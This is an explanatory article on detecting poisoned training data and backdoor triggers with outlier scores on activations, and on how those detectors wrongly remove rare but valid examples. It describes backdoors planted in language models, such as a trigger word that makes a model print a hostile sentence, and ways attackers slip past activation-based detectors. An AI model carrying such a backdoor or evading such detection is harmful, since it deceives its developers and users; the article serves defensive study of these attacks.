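# Telling rare but valid inputs apart from triggers and poisoned data in anomaly detection

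## Poisoned data, triggers and detectors that look for outliers

Anomaly detection means finding the items in a collection that differ from most of the others. In machine learning security, defenders use it to find training data that an attacker has tampered with and inputs that trigger behaviour an attacker has hidden in a model. Rare but valid data also differs from most of the rest, so the same methods tend to flag it.

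Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, encountered this problem with CelebA, a public collection of face photographs that researchers use to train classifiers to tell blond people from everyone else. To simulate an attack, they pasted a small white square near the bottom-right corner of photographs of men who were not blond and labelled them "blond". These doctored images made up 1% of the training set, and photographs of men who really were blond made up 0.9%. They then ran EPIc, a published filter that drops examples during training if their effect on the model's parameters is unlike that of any other example. EPIc removed most of the doctored photographs and about the same share of the photographs of blond men, but far fewer of those of blond women or people with other hair colours.

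The photographs of blond men are rare but valid inputs. They are unusual, but no attacker was involved and their labels were correct. A classifier should learn from them that men can be blond.

### Poison, triggers and backdoors

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of a model's training data. A poisoned example is one that the attacker has inserted or altered to change what the model learns. Attackers have many opportunities because developers gather reviews from customers, pay crowdworkers for labels and copy text from the public web, where anyone can publish.

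A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when an input contains a trigger, a pattern chosen by the attacker. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard example, in which earlier researchers added pictures of stop signs with a special sticker to a training set and labelled them as speed limits. The resulting model classified ordinary signs correctly but classified a stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit.

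Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues set two conditions for a backdoor attack in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023). The trigger must change the model's output, and performance on clean inputs must stay almost the same. Because of the second condition, a developer who measures accuracy on normal photographs finds nothing wrong. The developer also cannot test for the trigger without knowing what it is.

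Language models can carry backdoors as well. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the idea as a conditional policy. With x for the input, y for the output and T for the trigger:

p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains T, and p_baseline(y | x) otherwise.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes backdoors from ordinary malware in a model file. Malware is code that existing scanners can look for, while a backdoor sits in the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

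A small number of poisoned documents can be enough to plant a trigger in a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included documents with a trigger phrase immediately followed by random gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were too few. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Anthropic, one of the organisations behind the experiment, cautions that larger models and more harmful behaviours may not follow the same pattern. To catch poison on this scale, a defence has to act on tiny fractions of the data, where rare but valid examples are also found.

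Part of a trigger can also be enough to activate a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to print a fixed hostile sentence whenever the word DEPLOYMENT appeared between vertical bars, a trigger of five tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads). In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor roughly half the time, and a vertical bar alone could do it. People type vertical bars for ordinary reasons, so an innocent input can activate a backdoor its writer doesn't know about.

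Poisoned examples also differ in their labels. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker attaches a wrong label, as with the stop signs and the men falsely marked "blond", and a person who compares the picture with the label can see the mistake. In clean-label poisoning, the label stays correct and the attacker alters only the content. NIST gives the example of services that collect malware samples, where anyone may submit files but the labels come from antivirus signatures or other outside sources, so an attacker can alter only the content. Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples, but they survive label checks, so the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) advises defenders to look for anomalies in the model's representations or in the course of training. That search may also flag the blond men in CelebA, and their correct labels would rule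 out dirty-label poisoning but not clean-label poisoning.

Some attackers don't want a backdoor and may instead try to make the whole model worse, which developers usually notice in their performance figures, or target one group. In a subpopulation attack, the attacker corrupts the training data for one kind of input, for instance by adding mislabelled examples that resemble it, so that the model makes mistakes on genuine inputs of that kind. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues measure the success of such an attack by the fall in accuracy on the targeted group. For a backdoor, they measure the attack success rate as how often adding the trigger turns a correct answer into a wrong one. More generally, the attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker obtains the intended output.

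A subpopulation attack has no trigger. The victims submit ordinary pictures of themselves, so a detector that checks inputs after deployment has nothing to catch. The damage is also hard to trace, because a developer can cause the same low accuracy on a small group by collecting too few examples of it or by letting a filter delete them.

### Why defenders look at activations

Each layer of a neural network computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the output of the layer before. A layer's activations form a vector, which places the input at a point in a high-dimensional space. Inputs that the network processes in similar ways tend to be close together in this space.

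Chen and colleagues expected poisoned and genuine examples with the same label to produce different activations. A poisoned network labels both a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker as "speed limit", but it responds to the features of a speed-limit sign in the first and to those of a stop sign together with the sticker in the second. They recorded the activations of the last layer before the output for every training example in three datasets: handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. In each dataset, the poisoned examples formed a cluster apart from the genuine examples with the same label.

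*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) used triggers as small as one pixel, such as a grey dot near a plane that could be mistaken for a bit of cloud. Photographs vary so much that such a small change is hard to detect in the raw data. When the researchers compared 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images, the two sets overlapped in pixel values but separated in the activations of a late layer. They argue that training amplifies whatever predicts the label, and the dot predicts it very well. The trace this leaves in the activations, which they call a "spectral signature", provides one way to measure how far an example is from the rest. Mahalanobis distance is another.

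Work on language models gives the approach limited further support. *LLM Forensics* (2026), a paper from Inria, reports internal features that separate prompts with a trigger from prompts without it almost perfectly, in models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. But it identified those features by comparing triggered prompts with controls, which requires knowing the trigger. Although the activations contain the information, a defender who has never seen the trigger still has to find it, usually by looking for whatever seems out of place.

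### Filtering the training set and screening inputs

Developers use these detectors in two places, the first of which is the training set. The developer scores the examples, deletes the suspicious ones and trains on the rest or, with EPIc, deletes them during training. The methods of Chen and colleagues and of Tran and colleagues also filter the training set. Errors at this stage can remove valid data without the people affected knowing. If a detector wrongly flags photographs of blond men, their first sign of the error may be a classifier that gets them wrong.

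A detector can also screen each input as it reaches the finished model, as STRIP does, which Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also tested. If the detector wrongly flags an unusual but honest request, the person who sent it is refused or has to wait while somebody checks it. A run-time detector also has to judge each input individually, whereas a training filter can compare thousands of examples and may detect that a hundred of them share a white square.

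Federated learning complicates the first of these. Many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train copies of a model on their own data and send only the resulting changes, called updates, to a central server, which combines them. The server never sees the data, so its defences against poisoning have to work from the updates. Most try to identify and exclude updates that look malicious, or to limit the effect of extreme values. The trimmed mean does the latter. In the version that Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested, the server discards the two highest and two lowest values for every parameter before averaging. They simulated 100 clients, with ten taking part in each round. In one setting, only a tenth of the clients held any data from the under-represented groups, so on average each round included one such client. Where that client's values stand out from the other nine, the server discards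 them, and it can't see the photographs that might explain the difference.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most detectors give each example an outlier score, which measures how far its activations lie from those of a reference set. The reference set may be the rest of the training data or a small collection that the defender trusts. The defender then picks a threshold and flags every example that scores above it.

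Suppose, with invented figures close to the proportions in CelebA, that a training set holds 10,000 photographs, of which 100 are poisoned, and that the detector gives these results at some threshold:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

The true positive rate is the share of poisoned examples that the detector flags, here 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless examples that it flags, here 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

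A detector with a seemingly tolerable average false positive rate of 5% can have a much higher rate for a small group. If 90 of the harmless photographs show blond men and the detector flags 72 of them, the false positive rate is 80% for blond men and a little over 4% for everybody else. A table that reports only the average doesn't show this difference.

Some methods remove a fixed number of examples. Tran and colleagues start from an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples and remove 1.5 times that many from every label, highest scores first. On CIFAR-10, an image collection with ten labels and 5,000 pictures per label, a limit of 250 means deleting 375 pictures per label, or 3,750 in total. If the attacker has poisoned only one label, at least 3,500 of the deleted pictures are harmless, however good the score is.

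To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. This plot is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is the AUROC, which many papers call AUC. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The scores of a small group hardly affect it. In the invented photograph collection, a detector that ranked every blond man as more suspicious than every poisoned image, and all the other harmless photographs as less suspicious, would still have an AUROC of 0.991.

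### Unusual and malicious

Filters of this family rely on the observation that poisoned samples, as NIST puts it, "are typically different than regular training samples". But a defender who deletes outliers also assumes the converse, that samples that look different are poisoned. Blond men in CelebA are a counterexample, because they are rare in the dataset but valid.

Detectors that look for outliers can miss poisoned data and triggers. NIST reports that spectral signatures and the clustering method of Chen and colleagues both failed against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) describes triggers that moved a language model's internal representation of a harmful request towards those of benign requests. A detector that measured only the distance from benign requests would score such a request as less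 suspicious with the trigger than without it.

Defenders still use outlier scores because the alternatives require information they seldom have. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that many other detection methods need labelled examples of the backdoor or assume that the defender knows the attacker's goal. An outlier score requires only some idea of what is normal. But whether an example is malicious depends on where it came from and why someone put it there, and activations show neither. Defenders therefore need a further observation, from the model or outside it, that differs between a man's photograph with a white square pasted on it and a photograph of a man who happens to be blond.

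## What an outlier score on activations measures

An outlier score compares one activation vector with a set of others. Detectors summarise that set in different ways, and the summary determines which examples count as far away. The spectral signatures method of Tran and colleagues summarises each class with a single direction.

### Spectral signatures step by step

The defender trains a network on the untrusted data and picks one of its later layers. The method then treats each label separately:

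1. Collect the activation vectors of all training examples with that label and subtract their average from each, which centres the cloud on zero.
2. Find the direction in which the centred cloud is most spread out. This is the top singular vector of the matrix of centred activations, written v.
3. Score each example by ((h − h̄) · v)², where h is its activation vector and h̄ is the average for the label. The score is the squared distance from the average, counted only along v.
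4. Delete the highest-scoring share, 1.5ε, where ε is the defender's upper limit on the poisoned share of the class.

The score measures how far an example's activations lie from the average along a direction v. An example that is far from the average, but at right angles to v, scores near zero, so the result depends on where v points. The defender removes the highest-scoring examples for each label, then trains a new network from scratch on the rest.

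Tran and colleagues expect v to point from the clean examples towards the poisoned ones, and they prove a lemma that gives a condition for this. Let D be the distribution of clean activations in a class and W the distribution of poisoned ones, which make up a share ε of the whole (less than half). Suppose that neither has a variance above σ² in any direction. If the means of the two distributions satisfy

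‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then a cut-off exists, measured as a distance from the overall average along v, that separates them. Less than a share ε of the clean examples lie beyond it, and less than a share ε of the poisoned examples fall short of it.

The proof uses the fact that, in a mixture of two groups, a gap Δ between their means adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance along the line that joins them. If the gap is large enough, this outweighs the variation within the groups, so v must lie fairly close to that line. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much of any distribution can lie far from its mean, then gives the cut-off. The lemma requires a wider gap for rarer poison, about 11 standard deviations (√120) at ε = 5% and about 24 (√600) at 1%, though Tran and colleagues call the constant somewhat arbitrary.

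The lemma involves two distributions, the smaller one's share of the data, and the distance between their means. It has no term for an attacker or a wrong label. Suppose a class contains no poison, but 4% of its images show a valid minority group, W. If the mean of W lies at least 12.2 standard deviations (√150) from the mean of the other images, the lemma guarantees that the method can separate W from them. Tran and colleagues apply the lemma to poison because they expect poison to form a small, distant group too.

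In experiments from 2018, filtering training images by an outlier score on their activations usually removed nearly all the poisoned ones. The experiments added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one label of CIFAR-10, and the resulting networks gave the attacker's label to between 74% and nearly 100% of test images with the trigger. After one round of deletion and retraining, that figure was 8.3% or less in every reported run, close to the rate at which a network trained on clean data makes the same mistake. Accuracy on ordinary test images stayed between 92% and 93%. In most runs, fewer than ten poisoned images remained after filtering. In the worst run, 57 of 250 remained, too few to keep the backdoor working.

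In their measurements of the clean bird class, the top singular value, which measures the spread along v, was 1,194, and the second was 1,116. Adding poisoned planes raised the top value to 1,613 and the second only to 1,207. The poison had created a new leading direction, but clean birds already varied a good deal, so a weaker poison might not have produced the leading direction.

Tran and colleagues tested a mixed class by merging cats and dogs into "pets" and adding poisoned cars. The filter removed every poisoned car. But cats and dogs each made up half of the clean images, and training a network to give both the same label does little to make it separate them. A group that makes up only a few per cent of its class, and that the network does process differently, would be a harder test of the filter.

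### A minority larger than the poison

Suppose a class of 5,000 images contains 100 poisoned images (2%), 200 valid images of a minority group (4%) and 4,700 ordinary ones. The poisoned and minority images both lie at an average distance d from the ordinary ones, in perpendicular directions. The distance d is six times the standard deviation within each group, so the three groups hardly overlap.

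A group with share p at distance d adds p(1 − p)d² to the variance in its own direction:

- for the minority, 0.04 × 0.96 × d² ≈ 0.038d²
- for the poison, 0.02 × 0.98 × d² ≈ 0.020d²

The variation within the groups is the same in every direction, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The class is most spread out towards the minority, and v points within three degrees of that direction. A typical minority image scores about 0.92d², and a typical poisoned image scores less than 0.01d².

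A defender who has guessed the poisoned share exactly sets ε to 2% and deletes 150 images, all of them valid images of the minority. The new network trains on the remaining 50 minority images and all 100 poisoned images. A second round of filtering would find the poison, which is now the larger of the two small groups, but by then the class has lost three-quarters of its minority images.

This doesn't contradict the lemma, because the class doesn't meet the lemma's condition. The bound σ² has to cover all the variation among clean images. The spread within each group contributes about 0.028d², and the gap between the minority and the ordinary images contributes about 0.039d² with the poison excluded, for a total of 0.067d². To satisfy the lemma, the poison would have to lie about 4.5 times as far out as the minority.

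The example is idealised, but *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) reports the same misalignment in CIFAR-10. Clean images often varied much more along v than along the direction that separated them from the poison. In one test, 125 images with a single altered pixel produced a backdoor that worked on 63% of test images. The filter of Tran and colleagues then deleted clean images and left the poison, so the backdoor worked on 83% after retraining. In four of nine tests with clean-label attacks, the filter deleted no poisoned images at all. The paper doesn't break down the deleted clean images by type, so its results confirm that v can follow clean variation but don't show which kinds of clean images are deleted as a result.

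### Allowing for the spread of clean data

SPECTRE adjusts for clean variation before it looks for outliers. If the defender knew the mean and covariance of the clean activations, they could rescale the space so that clean data varied equally in every direction, which is called whitening. Directions in which clean images naturally vary a lot would then no longer dominate the outlier scores, and the poison would be easier to find.

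The defender has only the mixture of clean and poisoned data, so SPECTRE uses robust estimators. These approximately recover the mean and covariance even if a small share of the points is arbitrary, as long as the rest follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. With 4,096-dimensional vectors, this needs far more data than one class contains, so SPECTRE first reduces the vectors to k dimensions, choosing k automatically.

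It then computes a "quantum entropy" score for each whitened vector h̃:

score = h̃ᵀQh̃ / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1)).

Here Σ̃ is the covariance of the whitened class, and the parameter α controls how much extra weight the score gives to directions with excess variance. At α = 0, all directions count equally. As α approaches infinity, only the top direction counts, as in the method of Tran and colleagues. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4.

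SPECTRE found 124 of the 125 images poisoned with a single-pixel trigger, and the attack success rate fell to zero after retraining. It found 51 when Hayase and colleagues whitened the data with the ordinary covariance instead of the robust one, and none without whitening.

Robust estimation can't distinguish Gaussian data with a separate valid group of 1% from Gaussian data with 1% contamination, because the two are mathematically identical. It therefore leaves the valid group out of its estimate of normal variation, which makes the group stand out more after whitening than before. In the worked example, even if SPECTRE recovered the spread of the ordinary images perfectly, a typical minority image would still score about seven times as high as a typical poisoned one, counting only the two directions concerned. The minority is larger than the poisoned group, so it still adds more excess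 variance, and SPECTRE again deletes minority images.

### Mahalanobis distance

Measuring ordinary distance after whitening gives the Mahalanobis distance. For an activation vector h and a reference set with mean μ and covariance Σ, it is

M = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)).

In one dimension, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations between a point and the mean. In many dimensions, it gives more weight to deviations in directions where the reference set varies little.

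Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) popularized this score for neural networks in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They computed a mean for each class and one covariance shared by all classes, and scored an input by its squared distance from the nearest class mean. They tried to detect inputs unlike the training data and inputs an attacker had subtly altered to cause mistakes, but not backdoors. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the basic score distinguished CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.94. Adding small perturbations to the inputs and combining several layers raised this to 0.99.

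Lee and colleagues note that the score corresponds to the logarithm of a probability density. A large distance therefore means that, according to the fitted Gaussians, the reference set has few examples like the input. Lee and colleagues also suggest using large distances to discover new classes, which the classifier can then learn by computing one more mean and updating the covariance.

The distance from a particular class seems to contribute little to detection. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) tested a version of the score that ignores classes and uses one mean and covariance for all the data, and it detected foreign inputs about as well as the original. So the score can work without checking whether an input fits its predicted label, and may only measure how common the input's activations are.

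How common they are depends on who is in the reference set. Consider activations with a single dimension, and a reference set in which most examples come from a majority with variance 1. A minority group, also with variance 1, has its mean at distance d from the majority's and makes up a share p of the set. The overall mean then lies (1 − p)d from the group's mean, and the overall variance is 1 + p(1 − p)d². The Mahalanobis distance of a typical member of the group is

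(1 − p)d / √(1 + p(1 − p)d²).

For d = 6, it changes with the group's share as follows:

| Group's share of the reference set | Score of a typical member |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6.00 |
| 1% | 5.10 |
| 4% | 3.73 |
| 10% | 2.62 |
| 20% | 1.85 |
| 50% | 0.95 |

The group's members and the network's response to them are the same in every row. As their share of the reference set grows, they pull the mean towards themselves and widen the spread that the score is measured against. With a threshold of 3, a detector would flag a typical member when the group's share is 4% and pass the same example when it is 10%.

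Chance also affects whether a small trusted reference set includes rare inputs. If a defender draws 200 photographs at random from a collection in which 0.9% are of blond men, as in the CelebA experiment, the set will contain about two photographs of blond men on average, and about one time in six it will contain none.

In the class of 5,000 images, Mahalanobis distance gives a typical poisoned image a score of 4.5 and a typical minority image 3.7, so it ranks the poison first, whereas spectral signatures ranked the minority first. If the minority made up 1% of the class instead of 4%, its typical score would rise to 5.1, above that of the poison. Spectral signatures would then rank the poison first, because v would point toward it. Projection on v gives higher scores to the larger of two small groups, while Mahalanobis distance gives higher scores to the smaller, so whether either method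 finds the attack depends on whether the poisoned images outnumber the minority images.

### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues divide each class into clusters instead of scoring examples one by one. They group the last-layer activations by label and compress each vector to ten numbers. The k-means algorithm then splits each label's examples into two clusters, keeping examples as close as possible to the centre of their cluster.

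K-means produces two clusters whether or not there is any poison, so the defender needs a rule for deciding whether either cluster is poison. The simplest rule uses size. In the data that Chen and colleagues examined, clean classes split roughly evenly, 70 to 30 at most, while poison formed a cluster about as large as its share of the class. A defender who believes an attacker could have poisoned at most 20% of a class can therefore treat any cluster with less than 20% of the examples as poison.

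This rule works only if clean classes contain no small, distinct group. In the worked example, the best k-means split of the uncompressed activations would put the 200 minority images in their own cluster and leave the poison with the ordinary images. The size rule would then delete the whole minority and none of the poison. Compression rescales distances, so the actual procedure might split the class differently.

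Chen and colleagues tested classes with varied contents by merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and by poisoning the class of warning signs, which includes pedestrian crossings, road dips and traffic lights. Clustering the activations still separated poison from valid data with nearly 100% accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggest that poisoned images keep activations similar to those of their original class, which the network has learned to tell apart from the target class, whereas training never required it to tell a 7 from an 8 when both had the same label.

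If this argument is right, many harmless differences within a class will remain small in the activations. The argument is weaker for a group that the network can classify correctly only by learning features specific to that group. The merged digits don't test that case. Each also made up roughly a third of the clean class, well above the limit for applying a size rule.

A second rule uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. Clean classes scored 0.11 or less and most poisoned classes scored at least 0.15, but two poisoned classes scored only 0.09 and 0.10. The overlap was much greater in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), where many sets containing only clean images scored higher than sets that included backdoor samples, so a defender using this rule would have suspected the clean sets first.

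Chen and colleagues got their best results from a check that takes more computation. They trained a new network without the suspicious cluster and looked at how it classified the examples they had left out. It gave most valid examples their own label and most poisoned examples the label of the class they came from. A rare group may fail this check as well. A network trained without photographs of blond men may classify one as "not blond", and his photograph, correctly labelled "blond", will then look like a mislabelled picture from the other class.

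### Spectral scores on code models

These scores are still in use. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defence for federated learning, scores examples by their projection on the top singular vector of their class and assumes that the trigger creates that direction. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) reports that many detectors that work across different kinds of model still fit Gaussians to activations or use related statistical tests. All these methods assume that unusual processing leaves a visible pattern in activations, which is one of several assumptions a defender might make about backdoors.

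Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested spectral signatures on models that summarize computer code. Researchers in this field usually compute the score from the top ten singular vectors instead of one and delete a share of the data equal to 1.5 times the poisoning rate. Le and colleagues compared this setting with others in nine scenarios, which combined three types of trigger with poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. By their count, another setting worked better in six of the nine. In one scenario, the backdoor still worked every time after filtering with the usual setting, but only 4% of the time after filtering with the best one.

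The best number of vectors depended on the poisoning rate. At 1%, the attack success rate after filtering averaged 11% with ten or more vectors and 98% with three or fewer. The variance formula suggests that this is because poison with a 1% share adds only about 0.01d² to the variance. Several directions of ordinary variation can then rank above it, and a score built from only the top few directions leaves it out. At 5% and 10%, fewer vectors did slightly better, though the differences were within the margin of error. Defenders rarely know the poisoning rate, so they have no reliable way to choose the number of vectors.

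Le and colleagues repeated part of the test on Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer model with 1.5 billion parameters, at a poisoning rate of 1%. Using fifty vectors instead of ten halved the attack success rate for two types of trigger. The third type, a fixed piece of inserted code, activated the backdoor every time with either ten or fifty vectors.

Le and colleagues also looked at which functions the filter got wrong. With activations from the model CodeBERT, the poisoned functions it missed were longer on average, with more loops and conditions, than those it caught. With another model, CodeT5, the missed functions were shorter and simpler. They conclude that length and complexity can affect the activations enough to make clean code look poisoned. A long, complex but correct function is a rare but valid input, and its outlier score may depend on which model supplies the activations.

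Spectral signatures do worse still when the poisoned data has no obvious trigger. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) applied them to such data, and the best F1 score was 0.34, with 20% of the data poisoned. F1 combines the share of poison that the detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1.

### Detectors that combine scores

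Several recent detectors combine scores in the hope that each will catch what another misses. In *DUP*, Hu, Ding and colleagues (2025) screen language model inputs with a weighted sum of two scores. The first is the Mahalanobis distance from a set of clean examples, regardless of class, in the three layers that best separate the classes. They call the second a spectral signature, but it differs from the score of Tran and colleagues. It measures how far a single direction dominates the changes in one input's activations from each layer to the next.

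Hu and colleagues tested the detector on four language models and three text datasets, with a threshold meant to reject 5% of clean inputs. On average, the detector rejected 5.9% of clean inputs and missed 6.3% of inputs with a trigger, and its AUROC was 0.98. The layer-to-layer score improved detection in 10 of 12 comparisons, usually by about one percentage point or less. The exception was one model attacked with rare words as triggers, where the AUROC rose from 0.86 to 0.99.

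Most of the detector's strength therefore seems to come from the Mahalanobis distance, which depends on the reference set. The 5.9% is an average over clean texts, and the rate could be much higher for unusual ones. One of the attacks used the style of the Bible as its trigger. If somebody writes a film review in that style for fun, its activations will still look unusual compared with those of a reference set of ordinary reviews.

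*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) combines the two methods from 2018. On chest X-rays with 28% of the target class poisoned, the clustering part found 466 to 471 of the 471 poisoned images in each of five runs, with no false positives. On CIFAR-10 with half of the target class poisoned, a built-in rule suppressed the warning and the detector flagged nothing. On clean CIFAR-10 data, whether it flagged 3% of the images depended on the random seed used in training. The images were the same in every run, so these false alarms came from differences between the trained networks.

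Attackers who know which detector they face can also reduce the separation that scores on activations need, as Keenan and colleagues point out.

Rare but valid data remains a problem even when a detector requires several scores to agree. *TraceGuard* (2026) filters captioned-image datasets by comparing how examples rank on six features of the model's internal processing. On CC3M, a dataset of captioned web images, with no poison added, it removed 5% of all examples but 43% of those that ranked in the top tenth on at least three of the six features. The pattern did not hold in every test, but it shows that harmless examples can be unusual in several respects at once, and that a detector that looks for agreement may then be more likely to remove them.

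## Rare but valid inputs, and what is lost when they are removed

Whether it matters that a filter deletes harmless but unusual examples depends on what those examples are. A rare but valid input is an unusual input that arose without an attacker and whose correct answer the model should learn or give. Other kinds of input can look just as unusual:

| Kind of input | Example | Rare but valid? |
|---|---|---|
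| Member of a small subpopulation | A blond man in CelebA | Yes |
| Atypical member of a common class | A badly written 3 | Yes, if a reader can still tell that it is a 3 |
| Input from outside the training distribution | A house number shown to a network trained on CIFAR-10 | Only if the model ought to have an answer for it |
| Honest labelling mistake | A video tagged "drill phone" that shows something else | No, because the label is wrong |
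| Input that calls for special-casing | A request to answer in Spanish | Yes, if such requests are rare |

Members of a small subpopulation resemble one another, so one photograph of a blond man helps a classifier label another. A badly written 3, however, may look like nothing else in the data. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) argues that atypicality matters more than frequency in defining long-tailed data, which contains many kinds of example that are each rare. Both atypicality and frequency matter to a defender, because a small group can form a cluster, as poisoned examples do, while isolated oddities usually don't.

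Honest labelling mistakes are often mixed in with rare data. RareAct is a collection of YouTube clips of 122 unusual actions, such as drilling a phone or microwaving shoes. *Gen2Balance* (2026), a paper on recognising rare actions, reports that most of the clips had nothing to do with their label. After a manual check, only 22 of the classes still had 50 usable clips. Deleting the mismatched clips would improve the data, but a filter would first have to recognise them. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, describes mislabelled examples and useful examples of rare subpopulations as statistically indistinguishable during training. Methods designed for wrong labels tend to discard suspicious examples, which, according to *CARE* (2026), loses information about under-represented categories.

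Special-casing means that a model behaves differently on a narrow set of inputs, and it can be legitimate. An assistant that answers in Spanish on request changes its output language because of a few words in the input. Souly and colleagues trained a backdoor with a similar outward effect, in which a trigger made the model switch from English to German without the user asking it to.

### Hard cases

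A correctly labelled photograph of an airliner in a rare livery is a valid input if nobody has tampered with it. If an attacker had added the same pattern to pictures of airliners to plant a clean-label backdoor, the image and label could be identical, but the example would be poisoned. The two examples would differ only in their origin, which no outlier score measures. A model may even learn to use a livery that appears only on airliners as a shortcut to the label, much as it uses a trigger.

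A text in an unusual dialect can be valid and still lie outside the distribution that language-identification software was trained on. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) used such software in *FineWeb2* to sort 5 billion web documents into more than 1,000 languages. They point out that if the software has no label for a language, the pipeline either removes the text or files it under another language. The software also gives lower confidence scores to text in languages that have a close relative, so a single confidence threshold for all languages would discard more text in those languages.

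Heavy filtering sometimes helps, however. For Swahili, the threshold that produced the best model removed almost 65% of the documents. *DCAD-2000* (2025), which covers 2,282 languages, treats the cleaning of web text as anomaly detection, so a filter can mistake rare but valid text for bad data even when nobody is looking for an attacker.

When a rare disease looks like a scanner fault, the image alone may not show whether the example is valid. The model should learn from the scan if a biopsy confirms the disease, but if the mark turns out to be a fault, the same image with the same label is an honest mistake. *Generalized Biomedicine Discovery* (2026) notes that medical annotations concentrate on frequent conditions, while some rare diseases are clinically critical. A hospital may therefore have few confirmed scans for comparison.

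### Feldman's long-tail argument

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains why a model that ignores rare examples makes more errors on new data. The argument has five premises:

1. Each class is a mixture of subpopulations, such as different species of bird photographed in different conditions, and many of these are rare.
2. The learning algorithm doesn't know in advance how common each subpopulation is.
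3. It can't reliably label a subpopulation until it has seen an example from it, and a single example improves its predictions for the rest.
4. In a training set of n examples, many subpopulations appear exactly once. Some of them make up about 1/n of all data, so the model will probably meet them again, while others are so rare that it almost certainly won't.
5. A single example doesn't reveal which of these it is.

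To avoid missing the subpopulations that will return, the algorithm has to learn the labels of all the examples that appear once, including the useless ones. Feldman puts a price on not doing so:

err(A) ≥ opt + τ₁ · E[number of single examples that A gets wrong].

Here err(A) is the expected test error of the learning algorithm A, and opt is the lowest error that any algorithm could achieve. The factor τ₁ is the average frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once in the training set:

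τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹],

where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. In words, every single example that the model gets wrong adds the expected frequency of its subpopulation to the test error. For data such as photographs, where members of a subpopulation are similar but not identical, Feldman multiplies this cost by a factor for how far learning one member carries over to the others.

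The bound holds for any learning algorithm, including one that first filters its data. A deleted example counts as an error if the model can't infer its label from the remaining data.

Feldman calculates the added error for n = 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i). About 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation, and τ₁, the expected frequency of such a subpopulation, is about 0.47/n. With ten equally common classes, an algorithm that guesses on these examples gets nine in ten wrong, which adds 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or about 7 percentage points, to an optimal error of about 15%.

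A second distribution in Feldman's paper shows the effect of the fifth premise. Half of the data comes from subpopulations with frequency 1/n and half from subpopulations with frequency 1/n². With n = 10,000 training examples, about 1,840 would be the only representative of a subpopulation of the first kind, and about 5,000 the only representative of one of the second. The 1,840 would help with 18% of future inputs and the 5,000 with 0.005%. A developer who could tell the two groups apart could delete the 5,000 with almost no loss of accuracy, but in Feldman's model the training set doesn't contain the information needed to distinguish them.

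The loss almost disappears if no subpopulation has a frequency near 1/n, because each one then appears either many times or almost never again. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) also states that it is unclear how far such theoretical results apply to typical datasets.

Removing rare examples also lowers accuracy less when their labels may be wrong. Feldman scales the loss in accuracy by how much more likely the recorded label is to be correct than any other label. If most unusual examples in a dataset were mislabelled poison, deleting them would lower accuracy only a little. As long as the recorded labels are usually right, the algorithm does best to fit all of them, including the wrong ones.

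Feldman's model assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. This assumption fails when there is an attacker, who can present a trigger as often as they like. The bound therefore measures what a filter loses by deleting rare data, but doesn't account for the attacks the filter prevents.

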